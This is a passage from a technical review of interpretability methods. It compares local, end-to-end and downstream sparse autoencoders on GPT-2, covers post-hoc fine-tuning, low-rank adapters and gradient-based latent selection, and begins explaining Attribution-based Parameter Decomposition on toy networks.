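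Changes along one direction of GPT-2's residual stream never affect the output of $G$. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the stream's 768 entries before each block and again before the final prediction, so adding the same number to every entry makes no difference. Training a local SAE penalises errors along this direction like any others, while training an end-to-end SAE does not.

Most directions matter a little, so minimizing the loss means trading them off against each other. Suppose activations vary along two perpendicular directions, $u$ and $v$, and the dictionary has only one latent, so it can represent one direction and must omit the other. We call $d^{\top}Gd$ the sensitivity of a direction $d$.

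| | $u$ | $v$ on every token | $v$ on 1% of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average variance | 9 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Sensitivity | 0.01 | 4 | 4 |
| Squared error if omitted | 9 | 1 | 0.01 |
| KL cost if omitted | 0.045 | 2 | 0.02 |

The local loss keeps $u$, because omitting it costs nine times as much. The end-to-end loss keeps $v$, which varies less but matters far more to the output. If $v$ occurs on only 1% of tokens, however, its average KL cost falls to 0.02 and the end-to-end loss keeps $u$ as well. The switch comes at 2.25% of tokens. Two researchers could study the same model with the same loss and get different dictionaries because $v$ appears on 1% of one corpus and 5% of the other. (A KL cost of 2 is too large for the small-error formula to be accurate, so the figures are only good for ranking the directions.)

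The same thing happens when a sparsity penalty replaces the fixed limit on latents. For a feature of length $s$ on a fraction $f$ of tokens, along a direction of sensitivity $\gamma$, the best latent amount is $s-\phi/\gamma$, and having the latent lowers the average loss by

$$f\cdot\frac{\gamma}{2}\Big(s-\frac{\phi}{\gamma}\Big)^2$$

provided that $s$ exceeds $\phi/\gamma$. With $\gamma=2$ this is the earlier formula for the local loss, which in effect gives every direction a sensitivity of 2. End-to-end training replaces that constant with a quantity measured on the model, but frequency still multiplies the whole expression.

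GPT-2 has a direction much like $u$. Braun and colleagues found it at layer 10, where the activations vary most along it. Most of that variance comes from the first token of each passage, whose activation is very large. At all other positions, they replaced the component along this direction with its value from an unrelated passage. This changed the output by a KL divergence of only 0.01, the smallest change among the 30 directions with the most variance.

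The local SAE nevertheless reproduced this component accurately at every token position. The downstream SAE reproduced it well at the first token (a correlation of 0.996 between input and output) but poorly elsewhere (0.262). In a two-dimensional map of both dictionaries, one region held 593 local latents and only 2 downstream ones, and the latents there point away from this direction. The local SAE had apparently used hundreds of latents to represent something that barely affects the prediction.

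### Fewer latents for the same predictions

Braun and colleagues trained SAEs of each kind with a range of sparsity penalties and chose three at layer 6 that worsen the model's predictions by similar amounts. A latent counts as live if it fires at least once in 500,000 tokens.

| Loss | L0 | Live latents | CE loss increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| End-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
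| End-to-end with downstream term | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

GPT-2 small has a CE loss of 3.139 on this text. An increase of 0.145 means the spliced model gives the correct next token about 13.5% less probability, in the geometric mean. To keep the increase to 0.145, the local SAE needs about two and a half times as many active latents per token as the pure end-to-end SAE.

At equal L0 between 50 and 300, both new kinds of SAE increased CE loss by less than 45% as much as the local SAE did. The pattern was similar at layers 2 and 10 and in the small story model. At layer 10, for instance, the local SAE used 163 latents per token, while the other two used 62 and 70 for roughly the same increase in CE loss. Enlarging the local SAEs' dictionary from 46,080 to 76,800 latents did not noticeably improve them, and neither did doubling the training text.

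The number of live latents is weaker evidence. A higher learning rate reduces it for all three losses while barely worsening the tradeoff between L0 and CE loss, and the end-to-end SAEs' larger gradients during training may have had a similar effect. Whether end-to-end SAEs use fewer live latents also depends on what is held equal. For two layer-6 SAEs with an L0 of about 40, the pure end-to-end one had more live latents than the local one (25,000 against 21,000), although it increased CE loss by less than half as much.

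To check that the new latents were no harder to understand, Braun and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write an explanation for each of about 200 latents per SAE. GPT-3.5 Turbo then used the explanation to predict how strongly the latent fires on passages that activate it. Downstream and local SAEs with similar L0 scored about the same at all three layers. When SAEs were matched on CE loss increase, the downstream SAE scored higher by 0.08 at layer 2 and by 0.10 at layer 6 (95% interval 0.05 to 0.16), with no clear difference at layer 10. These scores make it unlikely that the downstream SAEs gained efficiency by making their latents less readable. They are weak evidence on whether the model itself uses these latents, since Heap and colleagues got similar scores from randomised networks.

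The latents give mixed evidence on feature splitting. For the word "by", the local SAE has separate latents for phrases such as "led by", "stop by" and "posted by", while the downstream latents fire on "by" or "from" in many contexts. One region of the map, where latents anticipate openings such as "Moreover" and "Finally", has 67 local latents and 3 downstream ones. But in another region the downstream SAE has 48 latents and the local SAE has 2, and most of these fire on the marker that separates documents. Braun and colleagues chose the regions by eye, so the counts illustrate differences but don't measure how common they are.

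Across the whole dictionary, the average cosine similarity between each latent's direction and its nearest neighbour in the same SAE was 0.166 higher in the local SAE than in the pure end-to-end one, and 0.04 higher than in the downstream one. This suggests that the two end-to-end SAEs have fewer near-duplicate latents, as expected if local training splits features more finely than the model's predictions require.

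### Whether the model still computes in the same way

Matching the output does not guarantee that the later layers compute it in the same way as before. Suppose they use only the sum $x_1+x_2$ of two entries of the activation. In the original model, $x_1$ equals a signal $s$ and $x_2$ is always zero. An SAE could learn a latent that writes $s$ into $x_2$ and reconstruct $x_1$ as zero. The reconstruction error is $(-s, s)$, but the KL divergence is zero because the sum is unchanged. The latent therefore points along an entry the original model never used. An ablation test would not expose this either, because switching the latent off would still change the prediction.

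Braun and colleagues raise this possibility themselves, and the pure end-to-end SAEs show signs of it. Their squared error is much worse than that of the local SAEs from layer 6 onward, though their final predictions are about as good. After the first token, their reconstructions average only 31% of the original length, compared with 92% for the local SAEs and 56% for the downstream ones.

Some of this shrinkage is harmless. Layer normalisation rescales activations before each block processes them, so a shorter vector in the same direction can have a similar effect. The penalty formula above also predicts heavier shrinkage in directions to which the output is less sensitive. But the gap between the SAEs remained when Braun and colleagues normalised the activations before comparing them. Shrinkage also has side effects, because later blocks add outputs of normal size to a residual stream that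 is now too small.

Braun and colleagues also trained two SAEs of each kind with different random seeds. The two local SAEs learned similar directions, as did the two downstream SAEs, but the two pure end-to-end SAEs learned quite different ones, with almost the same L0 and CE loss. At most one of two conflicting dictionaries can be the model's own set of features, and the losses are too close to help choose between them. The seed set both the SAE's initial weights and the sample of OpenWebText used for training, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

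Pure end-to-end SAEs trained from different seeds disagree about when latents fire, as well as about their directions. A difference in direction alone could be benign. If the output is insensitive to many directions, training can add an arbitrary amount of them to a latent with little effect on the loss, so two SAEs might have latents that fire on the same tokens and do the same job but point in different directions. A reader of the work tested this by comparing the tokens on which latents fire, and found much lower overlap between seeds for the pure end-to-end SAEs than for the others.

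Local SAEs are not always stable either. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that SAEs with 131,000 latents for a layer of Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their latents across seeds. ReLU SAEs with a penalty on $\lVert z\rVert_1$, the design Braun and colleagues used, were more stable than TopK SAEs. The agreement between Braun and colleagues' local SAEs may therefore be partly due to this design as well as to the loss.

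Unstable latents may also matter little. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2 that differed only in their random seed. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Removing the latents that almost never reappeared hurt the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even though four times as many unstable latents were removed. The unstable latents also spanned much the same subspace in every run, which suggests that the SAEs represented the same subspace using different directions.

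This reassurance may not extend to pure end-to-end SAEs, because Gerasimov and colleagues studied only SAEs trained to reconstruct activations. Pure end-to-end dictionaries differ much more between seeds and still preserve the model's predictions, so at least some of their unstable latents are probably important for preserving those predictions.

### What the downstream term restores

The downstream loss is meant to address the rerouting problem, and by several measures it does. An SAE trained with it has squared error at later layers very close to the local SAE's, learns similar directions across seeds, and keeps most of the gain in L0. In the example with $x_1$ and $x_2$, the loss would penalise the misplaced signal by $2s^2$ at each later layer where the two entries remain separate. If the next layer merged them and kept only the sum, the loss would not penalise the misplaced signal at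 all.

In a transformer the misplaced signal usually does remain visible, because blocks only add to the residual stream. An error $e$ at layer $l$ becomes roughly $(I+B)e$ at layer $l+1$, where $B$ describes how the blocks in between respond to a small change. The downstream term for that layer is then

$$e^{\top}(I+B)^{\top}(I+B)\,e$$

If $B$ is small, this is almost the local loss. The term discourages rerouting by restoring some of the squared error that end-to-end training was supposed to replace. Braun and colleagues acknowledge that the term may push the SAE towards less functionally important features.

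Many downstream latents closely match a local one, while others point in very different directions. Two downstream SAEs may therefore agree partly because both reconstruct the same statistical patterns in the activations, so their greater stability doesn't by itself show that they have found the model's features. The weight $\beta_l$ sets the balance between matching the model's output and reconstructing its activations, and the model does not determine its value. Braun and colleagues used 2.5 at layers 2 and 6, but 0.05 at layer 10.

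Rerouting is also a concern for transcoders (sparse replacements for MLP layers) trained on the output. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) checks for it by feeding the transcoders either clean inputs or inputs that contain errors from earlier transcoders. The results should be similar if each transcoder reproduces its MLP exactly.

### Tests on the released autoencoders

If end-to-end training finds the directions that matter most to the output, moving the activations along one of them should change the output a lot. Lee and Heimersheim tested this in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024), using the SAEs that Braun and colleagues had released. On about two million tokens of OpenWebText, they added a vector of varying length to the layer 6 activations, in the direction of a randomly chosen latent that was not active in the passage. They then measured the KL divergence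 between the original and changed outputs.

All three kinds of latent had more effect than random directions, but the pure end-to-end latents had the least when L0 was about 30. Local latents had more effect than downstream ones for short pushes, but the difference shrank as the pushes grew. Lee and Heimersheim had expected the opposite. They suggest that end-to-end directions are spread more evenly over the space, and so more closely resemble random ones.

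The analysis above suggests a related explanation. If training leaves a latent free to point partly along insensitive directions, less of its length goes into directions that affect the output. Whatever the explanation, the result is evidence against assuming that intervening on any given end-to-end latent will strongly change the prediction. It is weaker evidence about functional importance, because the test adds a latent in contexts where it would normally be inactive, and sensitivity depends on context. Lee and Heimersheim also warn that comparing SAEs at equal L0 may be unfair, since end-to-end SAEs preserve more of the model's performance at the same L0.

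Their curves also show where the small-error approximation breaks down. They extended each SAE's reconstruction error beyond its actual length, keeping its direction fixed. For the end-to-end SAEs, the divergence stayed low up to a length of about 50 and then rose steeply. An error of that length is not extreme, since two real activations at this layer are about 82 apart on average. A quadratic fitted near zero would miss the rise, so the matrix $G$ is a poor guide to how far a trained SAE can stray, although it is a good guide to what the loss rewards near perfect reconstruction.

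In *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, Chaudhary and Geiger (2024) tested whether the latents separate the model's knowledge of a city's country from its knowledge of the city's continent. They selected a set of latents for "country" and replaced their values with those from another city. If Toronto receives the values of Tokyo's country latents, the model should place Toronto in Japan but still in North America. The score averages success at changing one answer and preserving the other, so a swap that had no effect would score roughly 50.

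| Units swapped for "country" | After two layers | After six layers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2's own neurons | 71 | 73 |
| OpenAI's TopK SAE | 73 | 70 |
| Joseph Bloom's local SAE | 43 | 64 |
| End-to-end SAE | 54 | 44 |
| End-to-end SAE with downstream term | 59 | 44 |
| Directions found with supervision | 94 | 94 |

The supervised directions show that the two facts can be separated, but no SAE came close to matching their performance. The end-to-end SAEs did better than Bloom's at the earlier point and worse at the later one. Chaudhary and Geiger see no evidence in these results that end-to-end training helps to disentangle knowledge. Their comparison does not isolate the effect of the loss, since different teams built the SAEs with different designs and training. The test also covers only 40 cities.

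They found weak evidence for a more modest benefit. After six layers, the downstream SAE's squared error was about two and a half times that of Bloom's SAE and almost four times that of OpenAI's. But when the downstream SAE's reconstruction replaced the activation, the model named the right country 84% of the time, compared with 77% for Bloom's and 88% for OpenAI's. The end-to-end loss should produce this kind of result, with large errors in the activation but mostly where they have little effect on the model's output.

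The same SAE family failed badly after the model's second layer. With the downstream SAE's reconstruction at the city's name, the model got 1% of countries right and no continents. Braun and colleagues report that their two downstream SAEs at that point in the model increase CE loss on OpenWebText by 0.015 and 0.039. An SAE can evidently raise the average loss on web pages only slightly and still badly damage a particular ability.

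### Training on the measure of success

The increase in CE loss was a useful independent test of local SAEs because their training never used the model's output. It is a less independent test of end-to-end SAEs, which train on nearly the same quantity. Braun and colleagues anticipate this objection, citing Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one once people optimise for it. They answer that interpretability should prefer explanations that account for more of the network's performance, so it makes sense to optimise for that directly.

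This answer is persuasive if the goal is a sparse description that preserves the model's predictions, because the loss measures something close to that goal, and needing half as many latents is real progress. It is less persuasive if the goal is to learn how the model arrives at its predictions. The pairs of SAEs trained with different seeds show that many dictionaries can preserve the same output, and a better score does not identify which of them matches the computation. Quantities that the loss leaves out provide more informative evidence. The pure end-to-end SAE did badly on two of these, agreement at later layers and agreement across seeds. The downstream SAE is trained for agreement at later layers, so its success there is not an independent check.

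A low average output divergence on ordinary text can also hide failures on particular tasks. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested GPT-2 SAEs that were trained to preserve the information that simple linear classifiers can extract from an activation, not trained on the model's output. On 2,048 passages of web text, their output divergence was 1% to 3% lower than that of standard SAEs. But in all three pairs compared, they were worse at preserving the model's preference for the correct name over an incorrect one.

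Braun and colleagues' definition of functional importance relies on the same kind of average, because it refers to behaviour on the training distribution. A feature's importance therefore depends on the text used to measure it. OpenWebText seems a natural choice for GPT-2, because it is a public imitation of the web pages on which OpenAI trained the model. A chat model has no single obvious distribution, because it learns from web text and then from conversations. Its refusal direction could determine the reply to every harmful request and still have a tiny average effect on KL divergence on web pages, where it would seldom affect the next token.

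## Adding the output loss late: short fine-tuning and low-rank adapters

End-to-end training is slow because every step runs the model past the SAE's layer and backpropagates through the later layers. For local training, researchers can run the model once up to the chosen layer, store the activations, shuffle them, and reuse them for many SAEs. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, estimates that collecting activations for six end-to-end SAEs at a middle layer takes up to 48 times as much computation as for six local ones. The estimate multiplies a factor of four for the extra passes, two for running the whole model instead of half, and six because the SAEs can't share stored activations.

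Local SAEs take less compute to train than end-to-end SAEs, but they distort the model's predictions. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (Chen, Engels and Tegmark, 2025) cites an earlier result in which splicing an SAE into GPT-4 raised the loss to that of a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute. Both papers try to reduce this distortion by adding the output loss after local training. Karvonen adjusts the SAE, while Chen and colleagues adjust the model around it.

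### A short fine-tune on the model's output

Karvonen trains an SAE locally and then fine-tunes it on 25 million tokens, between 0.5% and 10% of a typical training budget, with the loss

$$L = \tfrac12\big(\mathrm{MSE} + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\big), \qquad \alpha = \frac{\mathrm{MSE}}{\mathrm{KL}}$$

The mean squared error (MSE) compares activations at the SAE's own layer, whereas the downstream term of Braun and colleagues compares them at later layers. The training program recomputes $\alpha$ for every batch, because the two terms can differ in size by a factor of 50 to 1,000 depending on the model and layer. It has to treat $\alpha$ as a constant when computing gradients, since otherwise the second term would just be the squared error again. The gradient is then

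$$\nabla L = \frac{\mathrm{MSE}}{2}\left(\frac{\nabla\mathrm{MSE}}{\mathrm{MSE}} + \frac{\nabla\mathrm{KL}}{\mathrm{KL}}\right)$$

so lowering the KL divergence by 1% is worth as much as lowering the squared error by 1%. The total also stays about as large as the original squared error, which means that a sparsity penalty tuned for local training keeps roughly the same strength.

In the main comparison, each SAE trained on 500 million tokens, and the fine-tuned ones used the combined loss only for the last 5%. Karvonen tested SAEs with about 65,000 latents on Gemma-2-2B and one with about 16,000 on the much smaller Pythia-160M. Fine-tuning reduced the CE loss increase by 20–50%. On Gemma, with 40, 80 or 160 active latents per token, fine-tuning matched or beat training on the combined loss throughout, in about half the time. With 20, it did worse and had not converged. The result at 160 is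 weaker evidence for fine-tuning, because local training alone was already about as good there as using the combined loss throughout.

Better predictions did not consistently make the latents more useful. Karvonen fine-tuned existing Gemma SAEs for 15 million tokens and tested them on SAEBench, a collection of benchmarks for SAEs. ReLU SAEs improved at identifying a concept from a single latent and at changing one fact about a city without changing others. They got worse at removing a misleading cue from a classifier, such as gender when the task is to predict a profession. TopK SAEs changed less and almost in the opposite way, improving at removing misleading cues and getting worse at editing facts.

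Transcoders can have the same mismatch between local error and output. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) trains sparse adapters with an added "bridging" loss that helps their outputs work with the later layers. Without this loss, the activation error remained very low but the output's KL divergence rose, most of all when transcoders replaced the model's final layers. An output loss is not yet standard, however. For example, *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains transcoders for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on squared error, plus a term that prevents latents from going unused.

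### Adapting the model around a frozen autoencoder

Chen and colleagues leave the SAE unchanged and train the model to work with its reconstructions. They use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap form of fine-tuning that freezes each weight matrix $W_0$ and adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$W = W_0 + AB$$

If $W_0$ is a 2,000 by 2,000 matrix, it has 4 million entries, while $A$ and $B$ in a rank-64 adapter have 256,000 in total. Training adjusts only $A$ and $B$, to minimise the KL divergence between the original model's predictions and those of the adapted model with the SAE inserted.

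The main experiments used Gemma Scope, a public set of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, and 15 million tokens of the Pile. The number of active latents in these SAEs isn't fixed, and adapters before the SAE could have changed it, so Chen and colleagues adapted only the layers after the SAE. The adapters removed 30–55% of the CE loss increase across different widths, sparsities, layers and model sizes up to 27 billion parameters. Although the loss fell on average, it rose on 37% of tokens.

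To compare training times, they trained their own TopK SAEs and adapted every layer of the model. The table lists how long each method took to reach a given CE loss.

| Model | CE loss reached | Local SAE with adapters | End-to-end SAE | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.60 | 12 hours | 37 hours | 3 times |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.57 | 12 hours | 243 hours | 20 times |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2.73 | 9 hours | 96 hours | 10 times |
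| Llama-3.2-1B | 2.70 | 70 hours | 156 hours | 2 times |

On Llama, the end-to-end SAE eventually reached 2.67, but the adapted model never did. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the end-to-end SAEs may not have converged after more than a week and that they did not tune the learning rates, so the largest speed-ups may partly reflect a weak baseline. The comparison also favours the adapters because they can change the model, while an end-to-end SAE has to work with an unmodified one.

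Karvonen compared short fine-tuning with low-rank adapters on Gemma-2-2B. Fine-tuning the SAE did slightly better than adapting all the model's layers and much better than adapting only the later ones. Adapters have a clearer advantage when researchers insert several SAEs at once, since their errors compound quickly. With seven SAEs in Llama-3.1-8B, adapters cut the CE loss from 7.83 to 2.78.

The drawback is that the latents now partly describe the adapted model rather than the original. Suppose the original model's next layer uses a direction $u$ but not a direction $v$, and the SAE omits $u$ but keeps $v$. If the two usually vary together, an adapter can change the next layer so that it uses $v$ instead. The predictions recover, even though the original model never used $v$. This is the rerouting that Braun and colleagues worried about, except that here it happens through changes to the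 model's weights.

Chen and colleagues reply that their training pulls the combined system towards the original model's output, so anyone already splicing in an SAE gets a more faithful model. They also measured activations after the SAE on 500,000 tokens and found them slightly closer to the originals with the adapters than without. This is good evidence against large-scale rerouting of the computation, but it doesn't show that the layers use the same directions as before, which a claim about the original model's mechanism requires.

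The SAEBench results have a related problem. With the adapters, the TopK SAE on Gemma-2-2B improved its best score for removing misleading cues from 0.448 to 0.526, and its accuracy at identifying concepts from one latent rose from 0.732 to 0.760. The SAE itself was unchanged, but the adapters also changed the layers before it, so it received different activations. The improvement therefore belongs to the adapted model and the SAE together, rather than to the SAE alone.

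### Gradients in the choice of latents

An SAE can also take account of the output without having it in the loss. Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Features that Make a Difference*, change how a TopK SAE chooses its latents. Instead of ranking latents by their activations $z_j$ alone, their gradient SAE, or g-SAE, ranks them by

$$z_j\,\big(1 + \beta\,\lvert d_j\cdot g\rvert\big)$$

Here $d_j$ is the latent's direction and $g$ is the gradient of the model's prediction loss with respect to the activation. The product $z_j\lvert d_j\cdot g\rvert$ estimates how much the loss would change if the latent were switched off. With the paper's setting of $\beta = 10^5$, a latent with $z_j = 3$ and a slope $\lvert d_j\cdot g\rvert$ of $0.5\times10^{-5}$ scores 4.5, while one with $z_j = 2$ and a slope of $4\times10^{-5}$ scores 10. The second latent has a smaller activation but ranks higher because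 the loss is more sensitive to it. A chosen latent keeps its original activation, and the training loss is still squared error.

Olmo and colleagues motivated this ranking by perturbing activations. The effect on the loss varied by up to three orders of magnitude depending on the direction. For small perturbations, the gradient predicted the effect much better than size did.

The g-SAE experiments mainly used layer 7 of GPT-2 small, with about 14 million training tokens. At equal sparsity, g-SAEs reconstructed activations about as well as TopK SAEs and raised the prediction loss slightly less. With 32 active latents, 34% of g-SAE latents were dead, compared with 43% for TopK and 29% for an end-to-end SAE. The largest difference was in steering, where adding a latent's direction to the activations raised the probability of the tokens it points towards by more than five times as much, on average,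 for g-SAEs as for TopK SAEs. Three human raters found the two kinds of latent similarly interpretable.

Because $g$ depends on the actual next token, the latents chosen at one position depend on text the model has not yet received, which may help the g-SAE in tests of prediction loss. Using a g-SAE also requires a backward pass, although Olmo and colleagues noticed no significant training overhead on GPT-2.

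*ScopeSAE* (Zeng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses gradients to choose a layer for each token. It multiplies each layer's activation by the gradient of the next token's log-probability, picks the layer with the highest score, and trains a single SAE on the selected activations. On Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, with 64 active latents, inserting the reconstructions lowered the CE loss by 0.20 compared with the untouched model. The effect persisted when the method used the model's own top prediction to choose the layer, so it does not depend on knowing the true next token. The same control would be useful for g-SAEs.

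Zeng and colleagues present the lower loss as an advantage, because the SAE discards parts of the activation that don't help the prediction. But it is a warning sign if the goal is to explain the original model, because the reconstructions improved text prediction by changing the model's behavior. The KL divergence from the original model's predictions was 495, compared with 109 for an ordinary TopK SAE measured the same way.

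### What a late correction changes

If an SAE needs only a short fine-tune to recover much of the lost prediction quality, the output loss may be correcting how existing latents write to the model, without finding new ones. Karvonen's smaller experiments support this for a large part of the gain. One of them leaves the SAE alone and applies a trained low-rank map to its reconstruction:

$$\hat a' = (I + UV)\,\hat a$$

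This is equivalent to moving every latent's direction from $d_j$ to $(I+UV)\,d_j$, with a matching change to the offset. Every latent still fires on the same tokens with the same strength, yet the map achieved roughly 60% of the improvement from fine-tuning the whole SAE. A rank-2 adapter on the SAE's weights achieved more than half. Adding the low-rank map after a full fine-tune gave almost no further improvement, so the map and the fine-tune seem to fix largely the same errors. Consistent with this, Chen and colleagues found that adapting only the layer immediately after the SAE gave 88% of the gain from adapting all the later layers.

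Zeng and colleagues provide a more direct test, though they ran it for another purpose. They froze their SAE's encoder and fine-tuned only the decoder with an added KL term. The KL divergence fell from 495 to 98, about the level of an ordinary TopK SAE, while the same latents fired as before. Their SAE's KL divergence started unusually high, so a typical SAE might gain less from fine-tuning its decoder. Other repairs that take little compute change the encoder. Yin and Townsend (2026), in *Rational Sparse Autoencoder*, replace its fixed nonlinearity with a trainable one that adds 20 numbers per SAE, and report better reconstruction at the same sparsity after at most 25 minutes of training.

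It is less obvious than it seems why changing only the decoder should help. With the latents fixed, a decoder that minimises squared error leaves errors $e_i$ that are uncorrelated with every latent. In the small-error approximation, with $G_i$ measuring how sensitive the output is to each direction on token $i$, the output loss has a slightly different condition:

$$\text{local: } \sum_i e_i z_i^{\top} = 0 \qquad\qquad \text{output: } \sum_i G_i\, e_i z_i^{\top} = 0$$

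If $G_i$ were the same on every token, the local condition would guarantee the output condition, and fine-tuning the decoder would not help. The gain must come from sensitivity that varies with context, from errors too large for the approximation, or from a local decoder that was not at its optimum. To the extent that the gain comes from varying sensitivity, the correction depends on the fine-tuning text, because the sum on the right runs over that text's tokens.

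Fine-tuning does more than correct magnitudes. Karvonen suggests that ReLU SAEs have more to gain because their sparsity penalty shrinks the latents' activations. But TopK SAEs, which have no such penalty, also improve, and the low-rank map can rotate directions as well as stretch them.

These experiments also do not account for the whole gain. Karvonen used cosine similarity to compare the SAEs' weights before and after fine-tuning. In the TopK SAEs and the larger ReLU SAE, the decoder changed more than the encoder, which fits the idea that the latents mostly kept their meaning. In the smaller ReLU SAE, the encoder changed more. Cosine similarity cannot detect changes in the length of the weight vectors. It would be more informative to measure the overlap between the tokens each latent fires on before and after fine-tuning.

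Using the output loss from the start seems to lead to different latents. Karvonen's SAEs trained on the combined loss throughout had CE losses similar to the fine-tuned ones but notably lower scores on several SAEBench tests. Karvonen suggests that training on consecutive tokens, which are correlated, may have caused harm. That is unlikely to be the full explanation, because the locally trained SAEs in this comparison saw the same unshuffled text. The lower scores don't prove that the latents are worse. As Karvonen notes, the latents could be closer to what the model uses but less tidy. A late fine-tune probably keeps most of the local SAE's features, along with any bias towards what is frequent and large in the training text.

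None of these papers tested the effect of changing the corpus. Karvonen fine-tuned the SAEBench SAEs on the Pile, the dataset they were trained on. Olmo and colleagues raised the concern that SAEs learn features of the dataset rather than the model, but they did not train on a second dataset. A short fine-tune on similar text is unlikely to add a latent for something as rare in that text as a refusal. If harmful requests to an assistant appeared once in every million tokens, 25 million tokens would contain about 25 of them.

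Fine-tuning on different text might do more. The team that studied refusals in Qwen wanted an efficient way to adapt an existing SAE to a new domain, and Karvonen's method takes little enough compute to try. One could fine-tune one copy of their Pile SAE on chat data with the combined loss and another on the same data with squared error alone, then compare how well each reconstructs the refusal direction. This would separate the effect of the output loss from that of the new text.

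## Decomposing the weights of toy models with known mechanisms

End-to-end training changes which reconstruction errors matter, but the resulting SAEs still describe a model through its activations. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) instead decomposed a model's weights, with a method called Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD). Nobody knows the true mechanisms of a language model, so they tested APD on tiny networks whose mechanisms researchers could work out, or at least guess.

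### Mechanisms as vectors of weights

All the weights of a network, written as one long list, form a vector $\theta^*$ in parameter space. A mechanism here means one step of the network's computation, such as recalling that the sky is blue. Braun and colleagues argue that each mechanism should also be a vector in this space, because training builds the mechanisms by adjusting the network's weight vector. A mechanism should lie somewhere between the zero vector, which does nothing, and $\theta^*$, which does everything the network does. A single vector can include weights from many neurons, attention heads and layers, so the method doesn't have to assume that a mechanism stays within one of them.

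If one vector stores the fact about the sky, removing it should change the output when the network uses that fact and make no difference otherwise. This assumes that mechanisms add together in the weights, which is approximately true in the toy networks. The APD team leaves open whether it is true in real ones.

APD looks for a set of parameter components $P_1,\dots,P_C$ that meet three requirements:

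1. The components add up to the original weights, $\theta^*=\sum_c P_c$. This is parameter-faithfulness.
2. On any one input, a few components are enough to reproduce the network's output.
3. Each component is simple, meaning that it spans few layers and has low rank. (A matrix of rank one reads a single direction and writes a single direction, so it has the form $uv^{\top}$.)

The second and third requirements come from the idea that the best description is the shortest. Suppose it takes $\log_2 C$ bits to name an active component and $\alpha$ bits to record each of its independent directions. Describing what the network used on input $x$ then costs

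$$\sum_{c\ \text{active on}\ x}\Big(\log_2 C+\alpha\,\mathrm{rank}(P_c)\Big)$$

With 1,024 components and $\alpha=8$, describing two rank-one components that are always active together takes $2\times(10+8)=36$ bits. Describing them as one rank-two component takes $10+16=26$ bits, so merging them shortens the description. If they are often active separately, the description is shorter when they stay separate.

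A decomposition can meet the first two requirements and still be worthless. For example, it could consist of expert networks that are unrelated to the original but each perform one of its tasks well, plus a last component equal to $\theta^*$ minus their sum. These components sum to $\theta^*$, and one expert is always enough. To exclude such cases, Braun and colleagues also require the output to stay the same when any combination of the unused components is partly or fully removed, a stricter condition called mechanistic faithfulness. APD can't check it directly because there are far too many combinations.

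### Five features in two dimensions

The smallest test case is the network of Elhage and colleagues that stores five features as the corners of a pentagon. It squeezes an input $x$ of five numbers, most of them zero, into two numbers and then reconstructs all five:

$$\hat x=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}Wx+b)$$

Here is an idealised version, with the pentagon scaled to make the arithmetic work out and every entry of $b$ equal to $-0.447$:

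$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1.20&0.37&-0.97&-0.97&0.37\\0&1.14&0.71&-0.71&-1.14\end{pmatrix}$$

Column $j$, written $w_j$, is the direction that stores feature $j$. The obvious decomposition has one component per column, $W=\sum_j w_j e_j^{\top}$, where $e_j$ has a 1 in place $j$ and zeros elsewhere. The third component, for example, is

$$P_3=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&-0.97&0&0\\0&0&0.71&0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

Each component has rank one, and the five add up to $W$. Suppose feature 3 has value 1 and the rest are zero. Before the ReLU, the full network computes $(-1.618,\,0,\,1,\,0,\,-1.618)$, so its output is $(0,0,1,0,0)$. With $P_3$ in place of $W$, it computes $(-0.447,\,-0.447,\,1,\,-0.447,\,-0.447)$, and the output is the same. The other four components contribute only interference, which the ReLU removes.

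Standard matrix factorisations can't find this answer. For instance, singular value decomposition splits $W$ into at most two pieces because $W$ has only two rows, and an input with feature 3 generally needs both pieces.

### One training step of APD

APD starts from random components and repeats four operations on batches of inputs.

First it runs the original network and estimates how much each component matters to the output. Removing every combination of components would take far too many runs, so APD uses gradients:

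$$A_c(x)=\sqrt{\frac1d\sum_{o=1}^{d}\big(\nabla_{\theta}f_o(x)\cdot P_c\big)^2}$$

Here $f_o$ is the $o$-th of $d$ outputs. The dot product estimates how much that output would change if $P_c$ were removed, assuming the outputs are linear in the weights.

Next APD selects the components with the largest attributions. It ranks them across the whole batch, so $k$ is the average number selected per input, and some inputs get more than others. It sums the selected components and runs the network again with only those weights. The minimality loss is the distance between the two outputs,

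$$L_{\text{min}}=D\Big(f(x\,|\,\theta^*),\;f\big(x\,\big|\,\textstyle\sum_c s_c(x)P_c\big)\Big)$$

where $s_c(x)$ is 1 for selected components and 0 for the rest. Some experiments also compare hidden activations, because different computations can produce the same output.

The simplicity penalty applies to the selected components:

$$L_{\text{simple}}=\sum_c s_c(x)\sum_{l,m}\lvert\lambda_{c,l,m}\rvert^{p}$$

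The $\lambda$ are the singular values of component $c$ in layer $l$, that is, the sizes of the rank-one pieces that make it up. With $p=0.9$, one piece of size 1 costs 1, while two pieces of size 0.5 cost 1.07, so the penalty favours low rank. Finally, the faithfulness loss is the squared difference between $\theta^*$ and the sum of all components. Training adjusts the components to lower

$$L=L_{\text{faith}}+\beta L_{\text{min}}+\alpha L_{\text{simple}}$$

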